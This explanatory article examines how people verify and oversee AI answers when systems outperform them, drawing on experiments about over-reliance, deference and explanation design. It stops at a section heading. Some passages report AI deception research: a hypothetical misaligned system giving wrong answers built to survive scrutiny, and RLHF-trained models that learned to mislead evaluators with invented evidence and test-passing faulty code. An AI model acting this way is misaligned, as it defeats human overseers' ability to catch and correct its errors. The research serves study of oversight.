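# Human verification and oversight of AI answers when machines outperform people

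## When can a person check an answer they could not have produced?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions in mathematics, law and programming, and on some tasks they answer better than most of their users. *Verification* means finding out whether an answer is correct. *Oversight* is verification together with the power to reject, correct or stop what the system does. People usually verify an AI answer by comparing it with what they know, what they can look up, or what an expert tells them. These comparisons become less reliable once the system is better at the task than the person checking, and an expert may be no more able to check the answer than the user is. Some still work, however, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

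### Finding and checking

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051, that is, to find smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. According to his account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020), he spent too long looking for a shortcut, turned to trial division too late, and missed the problem. A student who tries the prime numbers in order fails 22 times before reaching 83, which works. The shortcut is to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

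Someone who doesn't know how to factor 8,051 can still confirm in seconds that it equals 97 times 83. A hundred times 83 is 8,300, and subtracting three times 83, or 249, leaves 8,051. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a machine or a lucky guess. Checking saves more work as the number gets larger. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of candidate divisors, while long multiplication takes only about four times as many steps. Faster methods than trial division exist, but nobody has published one that makes factoring on an ordinary computer nearly as fast as multiplying.

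A person may be able to check only part of an answer they could not have produced. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes an office worker who pastes a contract clause into an AI assistant, asks whether it is enforceable, and receives a confident explanation that cites precedent. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited ruling exists. Checking that the ruling supports the answer is harder, because it requires establishing that the court decided the point in question, that the clause in that case resembled this one, and that no later court has overturned the decision. A lawyer can settle these questions with some reading, but the office worker may not think to ask them.

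Even experts cannot fully check some other answers by the time they are needed. A utility that must decide this year whether to build a power station may rely on a ten-year forecast of electricity demand. Its staff can test the arithmetic, question the assumptions and look up how earlier forecasts from the same source turned out, but they cannot score the forecast against the *ground truth*, the correct answer, until ten years after the decision.

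An answer may be quick to check, checkable with effort or expertise, or impossible to check before the decision is due. Which of these applies depends as much on the person and the deadline as on the answer. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, note that a user can often tell at a glance whether a generated image meets the need, whereas no general procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it is correct. Engineers can still test a particular program, and sometimes prove it correct. The paper's most telling example is a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a centuries-old claim about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and concluded that they could not certify it. For some questions, a computer can do this checking instead, if the proof is written in a formal language that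 lets the computer check every step.

Terry and colleagues also distinguish verifying an answer from understanding it, which they consider more demanding. A person can verify the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without understanding how anyone found them. A move in Go or a business strategy has no equivalent check, so the checker has to understand a good deal before judging it. When the program AlphaGo made the 37th move of a famous game of Go, for example, it surprised expert players, who recognized the move as excellent only after detailed analysis.

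### What "outperforms people" means

A claim that a system outperforms people describes an average over some set of tasks, and that average can hide large differences. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. The report also covers ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks that has 720 questions on 180 clock designs, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. The best model in the report answered correctly about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier". Newer models may well have closed this gap, but a user would still have to find out where others remain.

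A clock face is at least easy to recognize. Where people can identify the system's weak cases in advance, they can divide the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system and a person each handle 1,000 cases, of which 100 are of an unusual type:

| Cases | AI system alone | Person alone | System takes routine cases, person takes unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 routine | 882 right (98%) | 810 right (90%) | 882 right |
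| 100 unusual | 60 right (60%) | 85 right (85%) | 85 right |
| All 1,000 | 942 right | 895 right | 967 right |

The person is still worth having even though the AI is better overall, because the two together score higher than either does alone. This is called *complementarity*. It depends on somebody sorting the cases correctly before the answers are known. If the unusual cases look like the routine ones, nobody can sort them reliably, and the pair can't achieve that higher score.

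The usual scores for AI systems do not show an employer whether a human reviewer would add anything. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field concentrates on superhuman performance by systems working alone, and so implicitly aims at replacing people. The paper calls for evaluating teams of people and AI instead, but it is a position paper and does not show that such teams would perform better.

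### Deference and the case for checking

*Deference* means accepting the system's answer without checking it. In the example above, it gets 942 of 1,000 answers right, 47 more than the person gets alone, and takes no reviewing time. It is therefore a serious option and the baseline that any form of oversight has to beat.

Beating it is harder than it may appear, since a reviewer can go wrong in two directions. *Over-reliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or overriding one that is right. Suppose a reviewer examines all 1,000 answers and corrects half of the 58 wrong ones, a gain of 29. If the same reviewer also replaces 29 of the 942 right answers with wrong ones, about 3% of them, the gain is gone. More generally, let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share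 of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review beats deference only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*.

If a system is 99% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors still lowers overall accuracy by spoiling more than about 0.5% of its right answers. This limit gets stricter as the system improves. However, the inequality treats all errors as equally serious. When missing an error does far more harm than overriding a good answer, as with a drug dose, each kind of mistake needs to be weighted by its harm, and a much less accurate reviewer may be worth employing.

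People may deliberately defer to a system because of its record. *Automation bias*, by contrast, is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it, and it affects people who believe they are checking. Stein argues that reliability strengthens this bias, because users who rarely meet an error stop looking for one. His piece is an opinion essay credited in part to AI tools, and the claim needs support from experiments, but the mechanism is plausible.

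A reviewer with limited time would like to know which answers most need checking. The system's stated confidence could help if it has good *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 200 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 160 should be right. But calibration is an average, so a system can be well calibrated across a whole test and still be badly overconfident on questions about clock faces.

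Even when deferring to the machine works well, the most obvious reason to check its answers is that some are still wrong. Fifty-eight wrong answers in a thousand may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for prescriptions, and a service that answers millions of questions will give very many wrong answers at any realistic accuracy.

Another reason is that requests can be ambiguous. Terry and colleagues give the example "Write me a TODO app", which does not specify the programming language, the devices the app should run on, or what it should do. A system may satisfy one reading of that request perfectly and still deliver something the user did not want. A more capable system can better guess what the user meant, but the user remains the authority on it.

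Some questions have no ground truth to check an answer against. A patient choosing between a treatment with longer expected survival and one with milder side effects can get the survival figures from a machine. But the choice depends on what the patient values, and a record of accurate answers does not entitle the machine to make it.

Finally, the system's aims may differ from its users'. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish mistakes, where a system does not know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Their use of "knowingly" is deliberately broad and covers biases that a model has picked up in training. One example they give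 of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong.

A careful reader may come across an ordinary mistake, because nothing makes it especially hard to find. But if an answer is shaped to pass inspection, it is most likely to be wrong where inspection is weakest. A good record on questions that people can check would then be weak evidence about the questions they can't. Shah and colleagues treat this as a risk to prepare for and do not estimate how often it occurs. They expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap in capability widens, and for sufficiently powerful systems they do not rely on human overseers alone. Their "amplified oversight", like other scalable oversight methods, uses AI to help with the supervising.

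A poor check can also affect more than the answer being checked, because human judgements are used to train models. Commonly, raters score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Terry and colleagues point out that this requires raters who can evaluate the output effectively. If raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, training rewards the fluent wrong answer, and the raters' mistake carries over into the answers other people receive.

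### The gulf of evaluation

Long before chatbots, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) called part of this problem the *gulf of evaluation*, meaning the distance between what a system shows and what a user needs in order to judge it. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) illustrates it with an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If a display shows only the current level, the operator can still work out the rate, but has to watch for a while, remember earlier readings and do the calculation mentally. Another display shows the rate directly, which is what the operator needs to know.

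Hutchins and colleagues warn that practice can make a poor interface feel effortless without narrowing the gulf, because experienced users have only become quicker at crossing it. Similarly, if people who read AI answers all day find them easy to read, that is not evidence that they can judge them well.

In the tank example, the designer can close the gulf by measuring the right quantity and putting it on the screen. The gulf is harder to close for AI answers. Users of older software chose an operation, such as deleting a word, and saw whether it had happened, whereas users of generative AI describe an outcome and leave the method to the system. Terry and colleagues use the term "Validation Gulf" for the difficulty of verifying and understanding what the system produced. They raise the concern, without proof, that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be theoretically impossible to bridge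 this gulf completely. Narrowing it is still useful. *GUIDE* (2026) presents a tool for designers whose interfaces are produced by a generative model. The tool generates results repeatedly so that the designer sees the range of what the model may produce and does not have to judge it by a single sample.

Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind and is one of Terry's co-authors, has made such questions part of a wider programme. Morris (2024) calls prompting, or steering a model through typed instructions, a poor user interface that the field should phase out as quickly as possible. She argues that it confuses ordinary users and gives researchers an unreliable basis for their work. *HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025) considers how the field should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.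 It proposes work on interaction techniques, interface designs and physical devices, and on the field's methods for design, evaluation, benchmarking and data collection. UW DUB, a research community at the University of Washington, describes the same programme in its announcement of her January 2026 lecture.

Her most direct questions about judging answers are in a talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). She asks how to bridge the gulf of evaluation when a system reaches its answer by methods that are unlike human thinking or too complex for an individual user to grasp, and how to build interfaces for systems that may deceive the user, intentionally or not. These problems are harder than designing the water tank display, because that display's designer knew the correct rate and could test whether operators read it properly. When no person can verify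 an answer, the designer can't tell whether it is correct either.

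## How well do people catch the mistakes of a machine that is usually right?

In experiments where an AI system was better at the task than the people reviewing its answers, the reviewers have mostly done worse than they would have by accepting every answer.

### How good a reviewer has to be

As before, *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The right answers that the reviewer leaves alone make up *a* × (1 − *s*) of all cases, and the corrected errors add (1 − *a*) × *c*. The system and the reviewer together therefore have an accuracy of

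*a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Deference has an accuracy of *a*. Review beats it only if

*s* < *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

Rearranging this shows that *c* / *s* must exceed *a* / (1 − *a*). The table gives the limit on *s* for a reviewer who corrects half of the errors, and the value that *c* / *s* must exceed for any reviewer.

| Accuracy of the system | Right answers that a reviewer with *c* = 50% may spoil | Ratio of *c* to *s* that any reviewer must exceed |
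|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16.7% | 3 to 1 |
| 95% | 2.6% | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99 to 1 |

A reviewer can therefore catch many errors and still lower accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose two people each review 1,000 answers from a system that is 95% accurate, so 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The first corrects 40 errors but spoils 50 right answers, which leaves 940 right. The second corrects only five errors and spoils one right answer, which leaves 954 right. Only the second did better than accepting every answer, which would have left 950 right.

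### People and AI together in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled results are given in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

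| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The last row matters most for oversight because it covers cases where the AI is stronger, so the alternative to the pair is deferring to the AI. In those cases, adding a person caused a medium-sized drop in performance.

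In one experiment in the collection, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than if they had accepted all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, and more if they also changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones.

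Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. This fits the two examples, but the pooled data do not test it directly. If they are right, then as a system improves, choosing which of its answers to override becomes harder and people become worse at it.

Experiments that showed people an explanation or the system's confidence, two popular remedies, did not produce significantly better results than experiments that didn't. The type of task mattered more. People and AI working together lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options. When they created text or images, the results leaned towards a gain, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts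 of the task in advance, which is too few to establish whether this works better.

The averages hide very large differences between experiments, and the researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in ordinary workplaces. The overall loss also depends on the period. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023. The collection ends in June 2023, so it is also weak evidence about current assistants, whose answers come with fluent arguments.

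### A pair that beat its model

In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with a language model before answering difficult questions. They scored higher than both the model alone and people without it, which seemed to show that people could supervise such an assistant by questioning it. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped.

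Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and reached a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, the one of the two tests made up of factual questions, participants whose final answer was right averaged 4.5 turns of conversation, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Participants did best when they did not talk to the model at all. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Longer conversations should have helped if cross-examination had been finding the model's errors.

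Recchia and colleagues propose that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can give a higher score than either the person or the model would get alone. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 12 that the model gets wrong. The person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 42 are right. Together they get 72 right, although the person hasn't assessed any of the model's arguments. If a stronger model misses only two of the 30 questions the person knows, the gain over the model alone shrinks from 12 to two.

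The transcripts support this explanation but do not prove it. Difficult questions may cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the conversations themselves may not have done any harm. The explanation also does not cover Bowman and colleagues' other test, QuALITY, which has questions about long fictional stories that participants did not have time to read in full. Prior knowledge helped little on that test, and conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. People may have contributed other skills there.

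### Questioning the model and searching the web

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. In both experiments the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

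*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, describes the chat experiment in full. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring to the model.

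The published figures allow an estimate of both of the reviewer's rates. Each participant saw one question that the model had already answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right, so *c* was 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which means participants must have got about 18% of the questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. With that *c* and a 75% accurate model, any rate above 12.5% makes the final answers less accurate than the model's own.

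Even the 37.5% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a real way to check an answer, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

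Half of the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others. Only the 69% was significantly below the score for always accepting the model's answer, but the experiment did not establish that the arguments improved overall accuracy. An unplanned analysis found that participants who read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. However, the probabilities they stated were less accurate overall. The arguments had made them more sceptical of the model, which was right on three questions out of four.

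People had much better conditions in the web-search experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools. Half of them also received suggested research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

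Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Experts examined the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, the freelancers' research made them more confident on average in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. They had stated how likely each answer was to be right before seeing the model's choice, after reading it, and again after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants who found no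 evidence against the model's answer took that as support for it. One who wrongly sided with the model wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a search exposes 30% of a model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding nothing against an answer should raise confidence in it from 75% to about 81%. A search that exposes no wrong answers should not raise confidence at all. So the checker has to know how good the search was, and someone new to evidence law has little basis for judging that.

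Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, about as often as everyone else. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. These results show that some non-experts could research the questions well, but the group was small and was not part of the randomized experiment, so the results can't establish that seeing the answer first made the other participants less accurate.

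These results do not show that people cannot oversee stronger systems. Both experiments tested simple procedures with non-experts and two-option questions, and neither included a debate over several rounds. The researchers sized the web-search experiment to detect a benefit of about four questions in 48 from the suggestions, so it could have missed a smaller one. They say the results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight more broadly. The experiments do provide a test for more elaborate methods, which should have to beat deferring to a model that is usually right.

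### Accepting an answer without checking it

Few people will spend 20 minutes checking a chatbot's reply. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied what people do when checking is optional. They call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

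Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to AI could choose to consult GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation.

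In the opening experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without the chatbot.

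In another experiment, participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. Money and feedback had a larger effect. In an experiment with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others overrode 20%. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

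In the opening experiment, people who consulted the chatbot overrode about 7% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. According to the inequality, reviewers with these rates would do better than deferring to the system only if it were less than about 73% accurate, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one. With money and feedback, people overrode about 8% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, which would raise that limit to about 84%. These limits are rough, since people may override a system less often as it becomes more reliable.

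"Surrender" may also be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. People who usually get good answers from a chatbot have a reason to trust the next one, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Their experiment with feedback helps to separate sensible trust from inattention, because participants could see that following the chatbot sometimes led to wrong answers. They became more selective but still followed 58% of its wrong answers. Short experimental puzzles cannot establish the much broader claim, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) attributes to Shaw and Nave, that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

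A person who cannot judge an answer can say so and let a colleague or an expert take over. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that wrong AI advice nearly eliminated this response. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the researchers chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got them wrong.

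In the first of these experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%, yet those with AI were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people with AI more willing to decline, but still far less willing than people without it. The effect also appeared when the advice was on the screen without people asking for it.

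The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, according to IBM, and by design it excludes cases in which AI helps. It measures only over-reliance, not how often people would meet wrong answers in ordinary use. The finding still matters for any workplace that expects staff to refer doubtful cases to an expert, because staff who no longer feel doubt will not refer them.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

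The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how the developer trained the system. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its remaining errors harder to spot.

Wen and colleagues compared each of two small language models before and after such training. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and generated an argument for its choice. The researchers trained this model in two ways, with a reward learned either from human judgements of similar arguments or from users' general preferences between chatbot replies. The other model wrote computer programs. No large set of human judgements existed for that task, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests,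 which resembled the checks people wrote in a pilot study.

People then judged the outputs without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct, counting only tasks that both versions of the model got wrong.

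| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the passage questions, the share of errors that evaluators caught fell from more than half to about a third or less. Lack of effort does not explain this. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

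After training, the model used invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on this model.

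As a control, the researchers rewarded the models for matching the ground truth. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, and should be smaller where a developer can calculate whether an answer is right.

The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical value, because the models were small even for 2024 and three minutes is not enough to read a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens. But it showed with real evaluators that ordinary training methods can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. An organization that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch should therefore measure again when the model changes, even if the new model is just as accurate.

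## What should the screen show someone who has to judge an answer?

Some people accept a wrong answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. A well-designed screen can make checking easier, but several popular designs mainly make the answer more convincing.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. Someone who receives an AI answer can do the task alone, verify the answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking considerably easier.

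Suppose, for simplicity, that a system is right 80% of the time, a correct final answer earns the user 50 cents, and checking always finds and corrects any error. Checking then gains the user an average of 10 cents per answer, so it is worth doing if the user would do the work for less than that. If the system is right 99% of the time, the gain falls to half a cent. Checking a very accurate system's answers is therefore worthwhile only if it takes very little effort or a lot is at stake.

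Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall.

The drawn path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. This fits the account, because following a drawn path saves much work only in a large maze.

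The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers.

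In a study, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people gave up more of their pay for a drawn path than for written directions, so they evidently valued the easier check.

These results come from favourable conditions. The AI was no better at the task than the participants, who had solved 83.5% of the mazes alone in pilot studies. Every wrong answer also came with visible proof that something was wrong. A chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer rarely contains an error as obvious as a line through a wall, and the training that Wen and colleagues studied made such explanations harder to fault.

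### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Developers often aim instead for an explanation that accurately describes how the system reached its answer. This may help an engineer find faults in the system, but a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction usually doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

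The drawn path works because it is a *certificate*, extra material that makes checking an answer much easier than finding it. But it can settle only some questions. A path that crosses a wall is clearly invalid, but another path to the same exit may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. People would also need some reason to believe that no shorter paths exist.

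Highlighted text can be a better check on some questions than on others. If a system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader may miss the last line, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

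Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments with explanations. In 21 of them, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. In three others they did, but they also did so without the explanation. Fok and Weld judged that only the remaining five involved explanations that let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

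That pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Also, one of the five is the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where the gain may have come from what participants already knew.

When people can verify answers easily, even a poor system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly and a person who identifies 80% alone. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers, identifies the remaining images herself, and gets 82% right overall. Without a way to verify its answers, she would do better to ignore the AI.

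The same reasoning can favour deference. Fok and Weld argue that someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and that doing so is not a mistake even if the system is wrong that time. They would judge reliance by whether the strategy made sense beforehand. This standard is fair for the individual user, but an organization still has to count the errors.

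### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested these ideas at Google DeepMind on a more realistic task. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the ground truth.

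The researchers also trained a Gemini model to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.60.

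This AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individually, the 475 people who rated the same sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. Either way, replacing the AI with people would have lowered accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict for sentences where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

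| Sentences | AI alone | AI with routing to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 | 1,513 right (92%) | 1,513 right (92%) |
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | 169 right (60.5%) | 200 right (71.3%) |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 right (87.7%) | 1,713 right (89.3%) |

The gain was modest but statistically significant, and it came from people who were clearly worse than the AI overall. The amount of disagreement between the AI's runs was enough to sort the cases.

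Routing also makes it easier for a reviewer to improve accuracy. When a system is right 87.7% of the time, the reviewer has to correct wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they spoil right ones. On the 280 doubtful sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough.

### What the raters saw

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They assigned raters to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI's help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

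| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
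| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the selected quotations significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it also led raters to accept many wrong verdicts, which cancelled most of the gain. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. When raters saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the AI's errors also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

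Quotations can remain useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotations then gets the evidence without the mistaken conclusion. Similarly, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

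Raters took longer with every display than they did alone. Those who saw only search results took the longest, without a measurable gain in accuracy, so selecting the relevant passages seems to be an important part of the help. This is also a reason for caution about AI agents, whose records of their work can be far longer than a page of search results.

In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings from people who saw the quotations to take a majority vote. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on all the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when sentences were routed to people without help.

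### When the raters had gained practice

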